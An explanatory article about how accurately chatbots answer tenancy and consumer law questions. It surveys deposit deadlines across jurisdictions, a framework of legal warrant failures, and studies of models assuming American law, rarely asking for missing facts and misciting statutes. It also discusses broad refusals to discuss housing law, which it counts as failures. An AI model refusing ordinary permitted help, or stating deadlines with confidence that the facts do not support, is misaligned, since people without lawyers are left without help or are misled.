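# Legal accuracy of chatbot answers on tenancy and consumer law

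## What a correct answer to a tenancy or consumer question requires

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about tenancy law, which governs the relationship between landlords and people who rent their homes, and consumer law, which governs what private individuals buy from businesses. They may ask how long a tenant has to contest a rent rise, what a landlord may take from a deposit, or whether a shop must refund a faulty kettle. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in Czechia, the United Kingdom and California suggesting that more and more people take their own legal problems to a chatbot. Some of them are self-represented litigants, people who conduct a case without a lawyer.

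Answers about tenancy and consumer law are harder to judge than answers about chemistry or geography, because the law can differ between cities and change from one month to the next. A tenant might ask, "My landlord has kept my deposit. How long do I have?" without giving the place, the date or the type of tenancy. It is also unclear whether the tenant means the landlord's deadline to repay the deposit or their own deadline to complain.

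### One question, several deadlines

In California, the best-known deposit deadline applies to the landlord. California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California* states that a landlord has 21 days after the tenant moves out to return the deposit or send an itemised list of deductions. A tenant who is told only "21 days" knows when the landlord is late but not how much time is left to sue. Once the landlord is late, the tenant can claim the deposit in small claims court, up to $12,500, and a judge may add damages of twice the deposit if the landlord kept it in bad faith.

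British Columbia counts the deposit deadline from a different event. According to the Government of British Columbia's *Moving out of rental units* (2025), the landlord has 15 days from receiving the tenant's forwarding address in writing, and the tenant has a year after the tenancy ends to provide it. A landlord who does nothing within those 15 days may have to pay double the deposit. An answer that gives only the 15-day limit would mislead a tenant who never sent the address.

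In England, the most important deadline in a deposit dispute is the tenant's. Most private landlords must place the deposit with a government-approved scheme, which runs a free dispute service. Tenants usually have three months from moving out to make a claim, according to Citizens Advice's *Getting your tenancy deposit back if you rent privately*. The UK government's guide, *Tenancy deposit protection*, warns that there may be a time limit but doesn't specify one. It adds that landlord and tenant must both agree to use the service. If the landlord refuses, the tenant has to go to court.

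In Scotland, a tenant's deadline in a deposit dispute depends on whether the landlord protected the deposit, which the tenant may have to look up. If the landlord did, the tenant has 30 working days to respond to any deductions the landlord proposes through the deposit scheme, and a tenant who doesn't respond loses that money to the landlord, according to mygov.scot's *Getting your tenancy deposit back when you move out*. If the landlord never protected the deposit, the tenant has until three months after the tenancy ends to apply to a tribunal for compensation of up to three times the deposit, according to mygov.scot's *If your tenancy deposit was not protected*.

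In Ontario, a tenant who asks how many days a landlord has to return a damage deposit may wrongly assume that the landlord was allowed to require one. *Get your deposit back*, from the legal information site Steps to Justice, explains that landlords there may ask only for a rent deposit and a key deposit. *Paying rent*, from Community Legal Education Ontario (CLEO), lists damage deposits among the things a landlord cannot require. A correct answer should tell the tenant this before giving any deadline.

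A usable answer has to settle the place, the date, the type of tenancy or purchase, the rule, the deadline, the remedy and the forum. The place determines which country's, state's, province's or city's law applies. The date matters because laws change. In England, most assured shorthold tenancies, long the standard private let, became assured tenancies on 1 May 2026, though Citizens Advice notes that a tenant who received an eviction notice before that day may still have the old kind. Landlords must protect deposits under both kinds, so an answer about deposits that uses the old name may do no harm. Getting the type of tenancy wrong can do more damage. A lodger's landlord in England doesn't have to protect the deposit, so a lodger whom a chatbot sends to a deposit scheme's dispute service will have no scheme to apply to.

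The remedy is what the law lets a person demand or obtain, such as a repair, a refund, compensation or a tribunal order. The forum is the court, tribunal, ombudsman or agency that can decide the dispute. The same list applies to the faulty kettle, where the type of purchase covers whether the kettle was new or second-hand, whether the buyer ordered it online, and whether the seller was a business or a private individual.

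### Who makes the rule

Constitutions have mostly left housing to regional and local governments. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Role in Preventing Evictions* (2022) describes American landlord-tenant law, including eviction law, as a state and local matter with little federal involvement before the pandemic. Some federal law applies, such as the Fair Housing Act's ban on discrimination in the rental and sale of homes, but most of the rules are in state statutes and city ordinances. Renters' rights therefore differ from state to state and from city to city, as The Regulatory Review's *Tackling the U.S. Housing Crisis* (2026) points out. The Uniform Residential Landlord and Tenant Act of 1972 is a model law, though it may look like a national statute. The research programme Public Health Law Research (2019) explains that some states have adopted or partly copied it. It has no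 legal force in the other states.

Canada reaches a similar result by giving its provinces power over "Property and Civil Rights in the Province", as set out in Department of Justice Canada's *The Constitution Acts, 1867 to 1982*. Courts have read the phrase so broadly that some commentators, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Property and Civil Rights* (2019), treat it as the constitution's real residuary power, covering whatever no other heading does. It covers contracts, including leases and shop sales. In the European Union, the European Commission (2026) described housing as primarily a matter for member states, regions and cities, even as it presented an EU-wide affordable housing plan. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, says the same of tenancy law in particular.

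Consumer law has more layers than tenancy law because goods are sold across borders. The European Union issues directives, which set common rules that each member state must write into its own law. Its 2019 directive on the sale of goods makes sellers of new goods liable for faults that appear within two years, and lets member states set a longer period. A buyer in Lyon therefore relies on a French provision that exists partly because of an EU one. In the United States, a federal statute regulates written warranties, while state law supplies most of the unwritten promises about quality that come with a sale. A chatbot can state the EU or federal rule correctly and still give an incomplete answer if national or state law gives the buyer more rights.

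### How a chatbot produces an answer

Each chatbot uses a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until its predictions improve. The resulting model contains patterns drawn from statutes, law firms' websites, news reports and forum posts, but no collection of statutes that it can consult.

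A model giving a closed-book answer relies on those patterns alone, without searching or reading documents. The patterns don't reflect changes in the law made after the training text was gathered, so a model trained before the English reform of May 2026 may repeat the rule that the reform replaced. A model is also more likely to get a rule right if many web pages discuss it. Curran and colleagues suggest this is one reason accuracy varies by place, though they could not inspect the training data of the commercial models they tested.

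Their study also tested closed-book answers from late-2024 models. The researchers gave each model a short scenario and a city, and asked for an answer, a law with a pinpoint reference (a citation to the exact section or subsection) and a summary of that law. In one scenario, a Los Angeles tenant had waited 45 days for the return of a deposit. The model gave the correct deadline of 21 days and the correct statute, section 1950.5 of the California Civil Code, but cited subsection (g)(1), which covers something else. The rule is in (h)(1). The tenant could safely rely on the deadline, but would look careless quoting the reference to a landlord or a judge. Identical questions often produced different answers, so the researchers asked each one ten times and graded the most common answer.

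In a system that uses retrieval, a search of the web or a database first finds relevant documents, and the model then writes its reply using passages from them. These passages can include an amendment made last month, and the user can open the sources to check the answer. Retrieval reduces wrong answers but doesn't eliminate them, because the search may return a page for the wrong province, the passage may end before the exception that decides the case, or the reply may go beyond what the passage supports.

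### Claim, authority and context

Researchers call a model's false statement about the law a hallucination, but they define the term differently. Curran and colleagues compared the model's summary with the text at the cited reference. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue for a broader test, which they call legal warrant. They object to existing measures because a model can cite a real law on the right topic and still give advice that the law does not support.

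They write warrant as a relation among three things, *W(c, a, k)*. The letter *c* stands for a claim, *a* for the authority behind it, such as a statute or a court decision, and *k* for the legal context, which includes the jurisdiction, the forum, the date and the stage a dispute has reached. The relation holds when the authority

- exists,
- supports the claim,
- applies in that context,
- is current on that date, and
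- has the legal status that the answer gives it.

Section 1950.5 of the California Civil Code supports the claim "your landlord has 21 days to return the deposit" for a flat in Los Angeles, but not for one in Vancouver. Checking the answer therefore requires knowing where the flat is, as well as reading the claim and its source.

Taranukhin and Shwartz apply this treatment only to consequential claims, those where a change from true to false would plausibly change what the user does, or the user's view of a deadline, remedy, right, risk, forum or need for professional help. For a tool that serves the public, a claim is consequential if a reasonable lay person might act differently because of it. "You have three months to apply" is clearly consequential. "Deadlines vary, so check your local rules" normally is not, and neither is a definition of "deposit" unless the answer bases advice on it.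 The test also helps ordinary readers pick out the two or three sentences in a long reply that deserve checking.

### Thirty days or sixty

Taranukhin and Shwartz's main example comes from American federal procedure, where the rules are short enough to follow in full. A user who lost a civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs, with judgment entered on 1 May 2026, asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A chatbot could answer yes and cite Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which is a real rule on the time for civil appeals and does contain a 30-day limit.

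It also begins with an exception. The Fourth Circuit's *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026) makes the 30-day period subject to paragraph 4(a)(1)(B), which allows any party 60 days if one of the parties is the United States or one of its agencies. The department is an agency, so this user has 60 days. The chatbot's answer and citation would both have been correct if the opponent had been a private company.

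Another rule turns the period into a date. The Fourth Circuit's *Rule 26. Computing and Extending Time* (2026) leaves out the day of the judgment, counts every day after it, and moves a last day that falls on a weekend or holiday to the next working day. Thirty days from 1 May end on Sunday 31 May, so the period runs to Monday 1 June. Sixty days end on Tuesday 30 June. A user who believed the first answer and missed 1 June might give up an appeal that was still open for another four weeks.

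The opposite mistake would do more harm. A person who lost to a private company and trusted a 60-day answer would file too late. The court could then extend the deadline only if the person asked within 30 days of missing it and showed excusable neglect or good cause. A correct answer therefore states the deadline with its condition, as in "Thirty days, or sixty if a federal agency is a party," because either number alone would be wrong for one of the two users.

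### Eight ways for warrant to fail

Taranukhin and Shwartz sort the failures into eight modes, and one answer can have several. The examples below are invented, except for the misplaced subsection in the second row, which Curran and colleagues recorded.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The law, case or quotation does not exist. | A chatbot supports a refund claim with a section that the consumer statute does not contain. |
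| Attribution | A real source does not support the claim. | The answer gives California's 21-day rule but cites a subsection about another matter. |
| Authority status | The answer treats a weaker source as binding law. | A tenant reads that the 1972 uniform act binds a landlord in a state that never adopted it. |
| Jurisdiction | The rule belongs to another place. | A tenant in Los Angeles hears that the landlord has British Columbia's 15 days. |
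| Temporality | The rule is no longer, or not yet, in force. | In July 2026 a chatbot tells a new tenant in England to expect an assured shorthold tenancy. |
| Procedural posture | The answer ignores the stage the dispute has reached. | A tenant in British Columbia learns how to claim double the deposit, before sending the landlord a forwarding address. |
| False-premise compliance | The answer accepts a mistake in the question. | An Ontario tenant asks how much of a damage deposit the landlord may keep, and gets a percentage. |
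| Epistemic overreach | The answer is confident where facts or authority are missing. | A shopper who has named no country hears that faulty goods must go back within 30 days. |

The fourth mode is a jurisdiction error. If the user names no place, the model may assume one, called its jurisdictional default. The model can also give a real figure from another place as if it applied in the place the user named, which is called cross-jurisdiction substitution. The fifth mode is an outdated rule, which was correct for the user's place until it was changed or repealed.

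Taranukhin and Shwartz predict that existing tests miss the most in attribution, authority status and procedural posture, and somewhat less in jurisdiction and time. But most of their worked examples come from US federal law, where the jurisdiction is seldom in doubt. Answers to tenancy questions depend more on place and date, so the ranking could well be different for them.

### When the facts are missing

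An answer can also fail by withholding help. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore score whether the system chose the right response, separately from warrant. It may answer, narrow the claim, ask for a missing fact, warn, correct a false premise or abstain, and a good reply often combines several of these. One of their test questions is how many days a tenant has to file a claim when the landlord will not repair the heating, with no location given. "You generally have 30 days" fails because no universal deadline exists. Refusing to discuss housing law also fails, because the system could have safely explained how to request a repair. A passing reply gives that explanation and asks for the location and the date of notice before stating any deadline.

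A refusal counts as a failure because advice to consult a lawyer is of little use to a person who cannot get one. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite a finding by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their civil legal problems. This shortage also makes a confident error worse, because a self-represented litigant, with no lawyer to verify a citation, may take the answer as the best guidance available.

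The heating question was one of six in a small pilot. For each question, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three replies by hand: a default rule with a real source, a broad refusal, and a properly narrowed answer. From these 18 replies they drew 42 pairs of claim and authority to label. They based the default replies on real, relevant sources, so the sample was designed to include answers that pass a citation check but fail on warrant. The pilot shows that people can apply the labels and that the labels separate kinds of error that a citation check groups together. It doesn't measure how often models fail, since no chatbot wrote the replies, or test whether two lawyers working separately would agree on the labels. The proposed next steps include double annotation and putting 20 to 50 questions to several public systems. Taranukhin and Shwartz also say that their case would be weaker if warrant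 labels rarely changed the verdict that simpler measures give.

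## Establishing which place's law applies

When a tenant asks about a deposit deadline without saying where the home is, a chatbot can respond in four ways:

- **Ask:** "Which country, and which state or province, is the home in?"
- **Compare:** "In California the landlord has 21 days. In British Columbia it is 15 days from receiving your forwarding address."
- **Answer generally:** "Write to your landlord, keep a copy, and look up the deadline where you live."
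- **Assume a place:** "Your landlord has 21 days."

### What speaks for each response

Asking where the home is requires one more message from the user, but it can lead to a single correct deadline wherever that is. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) gives four conditions that make a question worth asking: a direct answer would have been wrong, the user is able to reply, the model could not answer correctly without the reply, and it can answer correctly with it. The deposit question usually meets the first three. Whether it meets the fourth depends on the place, because models are more accurate on some places' law than on others'.

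Comparing the rules of several places gives the user some information immediately, and works well if only a few places are possible. It works badly for the United States, where a full list would need fifty entries and a tenant whose state is missing from a shorter list may rely on a neighbouring state's rule. General advice, such as writing to the landlord and keeping photographs, is safe almost everywhere but leaves out the deadline the tenant asked for. It is more useful when the chatbot also asks where the tenant lives, as in the reply that passed on Taranukhin and Shwartz's heating question.

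A chatbot that assumes a place saves the user time when it guesses right, as it often will if most of its users live in one country. The danger of a wrong guess depends largely on whether the reply names the place. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, asked GPT-5.5 Pro whether shouting "I resign" at a manager counts as resigning, and its answer began "Assuming you're in California". A reader in Ohio could see that this answer was for somewhere else, but couldn't tell that from a reply such as "Your landlord has 21 days".

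In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) recommend that a chatbot ask for the user's location, or offer a short comparison if it has to answer first. If it assumes one country, it should state this at the start of its reply. They also acknowledge that frequent questions burden users, particularly newcomers who don't yet know the local terms.

Models seldom ask for missing information unprompted. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant, more than half of which lacked critical information. The models they tested asked a follow-up question in fewer than 11% of those cases, and larger models did no better. The researchers partly blame training that rewards direct answers. Their queries covered all kinds of subjects, but *LUCid* (2026) reports the same pattern for questions that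 depend on location, where models mostly gave American or other Western answers instead of asking.

Always asking about location would not be a good rule either. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a test of vague search requests, the share of clarifying questions that concerned the user's region ranged from 14% to 50% across models. Questions only about region produced nothing usable at least three-quarters of the time, because the simulated users often had no particular place in mind. A tenant's deposit dispute always involves a particular place, so asking about region is much more likely to help.

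### Which country's law models assume

Wang and Suresh tested which jurisdiction models assume when a prompt doesn't specify one. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed every country, statute, agency and local term. They gave each prompt in English and Chinese to four models developed in the United States (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B) and three developed in China (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B).

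They repeated the test with three versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer can give a model before the user's message. One version added no instruction, another told the model to be a helpful assistant and answer directly and concisely, and the last told it to give only its "single best response". This produced 2,520 responses. A bilingual annotator, who didn't know which model had written which response, labelled each by the place whose rules it mainly used. A second person relabelled 150 of them and chose the same label for 125.

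The table pools all seven models, combining the percentages that Wang and Suresh report for the American and Chinese groups.

| Language and instruction | US law | Chinese law | Another place | Several places | No particular place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, none added | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| English, helpful assistant | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
| English, one answer only | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
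| Chinese, none added | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Chinese, helpful assistant | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| Chinese, one answer only | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

Under an instruction that ruled out comparing places, 74.5% of English responses assumed US law. Without that instruction, about a quarter did, and most of the rest compared several places or stayed general. A user who writes "just tell me how many days" may have a similar effect, though Wang and Suresh didn't test this.

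By contrast, about half of the responses in Chinese assumed Chinese law, whatever the instruction. A tenant in Vancouver who asks in Chinese may therefore be more likely to get the wrong country's rules than one who asks in English, at least when neither requests a single answer.

The language of the prompt affected which country's law the models used far more than the developer's location did. Across the three instructions, the American models used US law in 43% of their English responses but in under 1% of their Chinese ones. The Chinese models used Chinese law in 51% of their Chinese responses and 3% of their English ones. All seven models showed the same pattern under every instruction. Wang and Suresh suggest that English web pages tend to mention terms such as "income tax" alongside American institutions, while Chinese pages mention the equivalent terms alongside Chinese ones. Their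 test can't separate this explanation from others, such as differences in translation or hidden instructions that providers add.

The results are only a rough guide to the answers a tenant would get. The prompts were short noun phrases, while a real question may contain clues to the user's location, such as a pound sign or a city's name. Only one prompt concerned housing, and specifically public housing assistance. Two concerned consumer matters. None of the prompts covered deposits, rent or faulty goods. Three of the seven models were small, with eight or nine billion parameters.

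The labels also don't distinguish a response that said "in the United States" from one that applied American rules without saying so, so the 74.5% includes answers whose mistake a user could have spotted. There is no label for a response that asked where the user was. The study involved no users, so it can't show how many people would have noticed the wrong country, acted on the answer or lost anything as a result.

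A broader test found an American bias in other languages too. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age. In the eleven languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses. Only 26% would be expected by coincidence, since some countries share the American answer.

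In most of these cases, the model gave the right local answer and added the American one unnecessarily. This happened in 17.5% of responses, while 6.5% gave only the American answer. Models trained to follow instructions listed more answers than versions without that training, and the longer lists were more likely to include the United States. Answers in English under-represented Australia, New Zealand and South Africa, so a comparison that looks balanced can still leave out the reader's own country.

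### The Open University test

Researchers noticed the American default soon after chatbots became popular. Ryan and Hardie's *ChatGPT, I Have a Legal Question?* (2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Bing and Bard in May and October 2023 on problems typical of those people bring to the Open University's free law clinic in the United Kingdom. Its six questions, written in everyday language, covered divorce, dismissal during pregnancy, a broken washing machine, a noisy neighbour, an unwanted online purchase and child maintenance.

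Of the 24 first answers, only 13% were correct, 42% were too general to tell users their rights, 25% were legally wrong, and 21% relied on the law of the wrong place, usually the United States. Bing, for example, advised the dismissed employee to speak to an "attorney", and half of its sources were American. ChatGPT 3.5 usually mentioned that the law varies by country, but the warning was inside a longer text where a lay reader could miss its importance.

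About half the answers in May defaulted to American law, and fewer did so in October. Ryan and Hardie asked three of the questions in May and the other three in October, so the drop may not mean the chatbots had improved. The test was also small and covered products from 2023. It is still useful because the questions resembled real ones and two qualified lawyers marked the answers.

When a first answer wasn't based on English law, Ryan and Hardie usually followed up with "Is there any English law which covers this problem?" In the washing machine case, all four chatbots then referred to the Consumer Rights Act 2015, the correct statute. But Bard again told the buyer to complain to the "Consumer Protection Agency", which doesn't exist in the United Kingdom.

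### How well models ask for missing facts

A legal question may leave out facts other than the user's location. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the missing fact is a detail of the dispute, such as who paid for a house. They first asked 16 students to read about real Chinese civil cases and then describe them from memory, as if seeking advice. Law students included 87% of the details that decided the cases, while students without legal training included 68%. Lay people are therefore likely to leave out important details without realising it.

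The researchers then gave incomplete descriptions to GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5 without telling the models to look for gaps. The models flagged the information as inadequate in only 4% to 7% of cases, and immediately predicted the court's decision in 34% to 41%. They were a little more careful in another 27% to 35%, where they described how the outcome would depend on the missing fact, much as a comparison of places shows how a deadline depends on the place.

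For their main test, Zhang and colleagues used 432 court judgments, including twelve lease disputes and twelve product liability cases. They prepared a complete and an incomplete consultation for each. Ten models had to predict the court's decision if they had enough facts, and otherwise ask one question at a time. Claude Opus 5 did best overall at distinguishing the two kinds of consultation. It recognised 84% of the incomplete ones but mistook 39% of the complete ones for incomplete. Telling a model to ask when necessary therefore leads to many unnecessary questions, though these do less harm than a confident prediction made without a crucial fact.

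The models also had difficulty choosing what to ask. When the researchers required a question and allowed two attempts, Claude Opus 5 asked at least one useful question in 74% of cases, the highest rate of any model.

Useful questions improved the predictions. The researchers scored the models on a scale where 1 means full agreement with the court and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 on the incomplete consultations without asking questions, 0.52 after asking its own questions, and 0.65 with the complete consultation. In a separate experiment, the researchers made the questions miss the crucial facts, and its score fell to 0.39, lower than when it asked nothing.

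The models also scored lower when users corrected themselves. In one version of the test, the user gave an incomplete or mistaken reply and corrected it in the next message. Compared with conversations in which users replied accurately the first time, scores fell from 0.52 to 0.45 for Claude Opus 5, from 0.48 to 0.43 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 0.43 to 0.39 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A tenant who writes "Sorry, I meant Scotland, not England" therefore has reason to check that the whole answer has changed, including the forum and the remedy. This evidence is indirect, because the cases were all Chinese, another model played the users, and none of the corrections concerned the country.

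Four American lawyers who reviewed conversations about immigration, foreclosure and personal injury for Escher and colleagues similarly found that chatbots failed to ask for facts that a sound analysis required. The same study compared conversations that named the user's location with otherwise identical ones that did not. Naming the location made 21 of 23 models more likely to apply the law to the user's own situation. The typical increase was only 4.4 percentage points, so the models gave specific advice almost as often when the conversation did not show which state's law applied.

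Clarifying questions can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat in Chicago. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. Half of the participants answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation. They were more satisfied than the others, but they spent less time checking and accepted more of the faulty recommendations unchanged. They were especially likely to miss an error in something a question had covered. None of the tasks was legal, but a tenant who has just told a chatbot where they live could easily put too much trust in the deadline it then gives.

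### A tenant in Glasgow and a tenant in Berlin

Ryan and Hardie point out in *We asked ChatGPT for legal advice* that the law on renting differs between England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland, so a chatbot needs to know which of them a tenant lives in. Suppose a tenant in Glasgow writes, "I rent in the UK and my landlord has kept my deposit. How long do I have?" If the chatbot treats "UK" as England, the tenant may count on England's three months and miss Scotland's 30 working days for responding to proposed deductions.

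The chatbot's wording can reinforce the mistaken belief that one set of rules covers the whole UK. In the Open University test, ChatGPT 4 used the phrase "the law of the UK" in five of its six answers, including one about divorce, which works differently in Scotland. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations over several messages, reports that models may build a professional-sounding analysis on a client's misunderstanding of the law, which could include this one.

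It is better to ask "Is the home in England, Wales, Scotland or Northern Ireland?" than "Which country are you in?", because the tenant could answer the second question with "the UK" again. The first question is about the home because the tenant may have moved away since. A comparison of each place's law would also work, since it needs only four entries and the tenant will know which one applies.

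Suppose a tenant in Berlin writes in English, "My landlord is raising my rent. How long do I have to object?" The message doesn't name a place, and the use of English wrongly suggests an English-speaking country. Wang and Suresh's results suggest that the chatbot might assume American law, particularly if the tenant demands a single answer. It might instead list several countries, but a list aimed at English speakers could easily omit Germany. General advice to check the lease and reply in writing would do no harm, but it wouldn't tell the tenant the deadline for objecting.

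Writing in German would be a better clue, but not a reliable one. People also speak German in Austria and Switzerland, and Mor-Lan and colleagues tested for the American bias in German, among other languages. The tenant can remove the doubt in any language by adding "The flat is in Berlin, Germany" to the question. If the tenant doesn't, the chatbot needs to ask where the flat is before it gives a deadline.

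## How accuracy varies from one place to another

Chatbots make more mistakes about the law in some places than in others, and they may state the local law wrongly even when a tenant tells them where the flat is. The main comparison between cities dates from late 2024, when researchers asked three models about the same problems in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Tests from 2026 cover newer models and other countries, and two of them deal with tenancy law, but none repeats the three-city comparison.

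### The same problems in three cities

Testing a model on each place's statutes would not give a fair comparison, because the statutes differ in length and subject, so a lower score might reflect a longer statute. Curran and colleagues instead used functionalism, an approach from comparative law that starts from a practical problem and compares how different legal systems solve it.

They chose 100 real posts from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice, 25 each about housing, employment, family matters, and crime or traffic. They shortened each post to a sentence or two and a question, and removed words that gave away the place, such as "DMV", an American name for the office that issues driving licences. They then put each scenario to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, setting it in each city in turn.

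This produced 900 answers. Two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, looked up each cited law and compared its text with the model's summary. They called a summary accurate if it was right in all essential respects, a minor hallucination if it was right in most, and a major hallucination otherwise. Both lawyers graded the same 216 answers, and their agreement score was 0.66, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

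| City | All topics, any error | All topics, major error | Housing, any error | Housing, major error | Employment, any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 55% | 29% | 43% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 61% | 41% | 48% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 79% | 61% | 41% |

Housing had the highest error rate of the four topics, and Sydney had the highest rate for housing. Only 10 of the 75 Sydney housing answers were accurate. The models cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, 32 times, and none of those 32 answers was fully accurate. (The paper's breakdown by topic appears to swap the headings for minor and major errors, but the rates printed beside the counts settle which is which.)

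Although Sydney did worse on some other topics, its employment answers contained errors slightly less often than those for Los Angeles. Australian employment law is largely federal, while tenancy law is left to the states, so the same model could give a Sydney worker much more accurate answers than a Sydney tenant.

The differences between cities are too large to attribute to chance when all three models are pooled. For GPT-4o and Gemini separately, only the difference in major errors was statistically significant. GPT-4o made major errors in 13% of its answers for Los Angeles, 40% for London and 38% for Sydney.

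Three features of the test make the exact percentages less reliable. The housing figures come from only 25 scenarios. r/legaladvice is also a largely American forum, so its users' problems may fit Californian law better than English or Australian law. Finally, the models could reply that no written law applied. They did so 86 times, and 75 of those replies came from Gemini. The published rates count these replies as free of error. Excluding them raises the error rates to 50% for Los Angeles, 61% for London and 68% for Sydney.

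### A right deadline can count as an error

The lawyers graded each answer's summary of the provision it cited, not its advice. They recorded a minor hallucination in the Los Angeles deposit case, where the answer gave the correct 21-day deadline and got only the subsection wrong. The 55% error rate for Los Angeles housing therefore includes answers that gave a deadline a tenant could safely have used.

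Advice in an answer marked as a major hallucination may still be correct. In one Sydney scenario, a person facing a serious criminal charge was thinking of fleeing before the final court date. The model's answer was that the court could go ahead without the defendant and issue an arrest warrant. It cited a section of a New South Wales act on the administration of sentences, but that section covers offenders who dispute the information behind a revoked parole order. The lawyers marked the summary as a major hallucination because it had nothing to do with the section, but they did not say whether the advice was correct.

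A model could also summarise a section on deposits accurately and then apply it to a lodger whom the section does not cover. Curran and colleagues checked whether each answer addressed the question and whether the summary appeared to support the answer, and they confirmed both in all but 22 of the 900 cases. But an answer can pass both checks and still be wrong for the user. The lawyers graded the answers for each city in the same way, so the rates are more useful for comparing cities than for estimating how often a tenant would receive bad advice.

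Only 0.5% of the answers cited a law that did not exist. The other errors were citations of nonexistent sections of real laws, or summaries that did not match the section. All three models cited the same law in about 40% of cases, but the same section in only 8%. A user who wants to look up the rule can therefore start with the named statute, but should expect to search for the section.

### Newer models on Colombian law

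The models that Curran and colleagues tested are now two years old, so their error rates are best treated as a record of how older models performed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, most of them newer, on 1,042 questions in ten areas of law. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and specialists reviewed them. The models had no internet access.

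On the 305 multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 90.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 86.9% and GPT-5.4 at 85.9%. The weakest model scored 57.7%, while random guessing among the four options would score 25%. Average accuracy across models was lowest in procedural and administrative law, at 71% each, and highest in labour law, at 81%.

Weakness in procedural law matters to tenants and shoppers because procedural law covers where and how to bring a claim. No model correctly answered a question about which authority has jurisdiction over consumer protection matters. The right option was "both", and the researchers observed that models tend to overlook such options and choose a single concrete one. A shopper who received the models' answer would have learned of only one of the two authorities.

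Multiple-choice scores also overstate how accurate a chatbot will be for its users, because their questions don't come with four options to choose from. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) cites earlier work in which models could answer legal multiple-choice exams from the options alone.

Manrique and colleagues therefore also set 737 questions that required a written answer. Two models, GPT-4.1 and GLM 5.2 (which was also among the 15 tested), compared each answer with one written by an expert and scored its factual agreement from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 0.451. Partly matching answers earned partial scores, and a valid answer worded differently from the expert's could lose marks, so this average doesn't mean that 45% of its answers were correct.

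A legal team read a sample of answers from all 15 models, without knowing which model had written each one, and rated 42% of them useful to a practising lawyer. An automatic judge rated only 9% of the same sample useful. The team and the automatic judge ranked the models in nearly the same order, so the test is better for comparing the models' reliability than for measuring it.

The researchers also examined 5,140 references to specific laws. Across all models, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% cited a real law that did not support the claim, and 1.6% cited a law that did not exist. GPT-5.4's references were correct 90.3% of the time, and the weakest model's 23.1%. GPT-5.4 also judged these references, but the legal team checked and found no sign that it favoured its own answers.

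The researchers scored how directly each reply addressed the question and found that this was almost unrelated to whether the reply was correct. Users can therefore tell very little about an answer's accuracy from how well it seems to respond to their question.

These results show that current models can still have trouble writing a correct answer about a national legal system, even when they pick the right option from a list. They can't show whether models do worse on Colombian law than on Californian law, because the test didn't include equivalent questions about anywhere outside Colombia.

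### Tenancy tests in New South Wales and Ontario

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) have since tested a model on residential tenancy law in New South Wales, where the late-2024 models did badly. For *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, they wrote 2,000 questions and kept 300 for the final test. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, passages from the law to work from, and two legal experts graded its answers.

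The model reached the correct outcome in 82.3% of cases, but 20.7% of its responses contained at least one serious failure. Serious failures included giving a deadline that the sources didn't support, applying a rule from the wrong jurisdiction or type of tenancy, and answering directly when the system should have asked for a missing fact. After the researchers added a series of checks, the share of responses with a serious failure fell to 5.7%, while accuracy rose only slightly, to 84.0%.

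With every check in place, 86% of responses about the condition and use of the property met all the criteria, compared with 76% of those about disputes and ending a tenancy. Tenants with questions about disputes or ending a tenancy are especially likely to need a correct deadline.

The 21% and over 80% figures for New South Wales tenancy law come from different kinds of test, so they don't show a rise in models' accuracy from one to the other. Curran and colleagues tested models without giving them the law, and scored the summary of a cited section. Liang and colleagues supplied the law and scored the outcome. Their newer test suggests that even a small model can handle this law much better when given the text.

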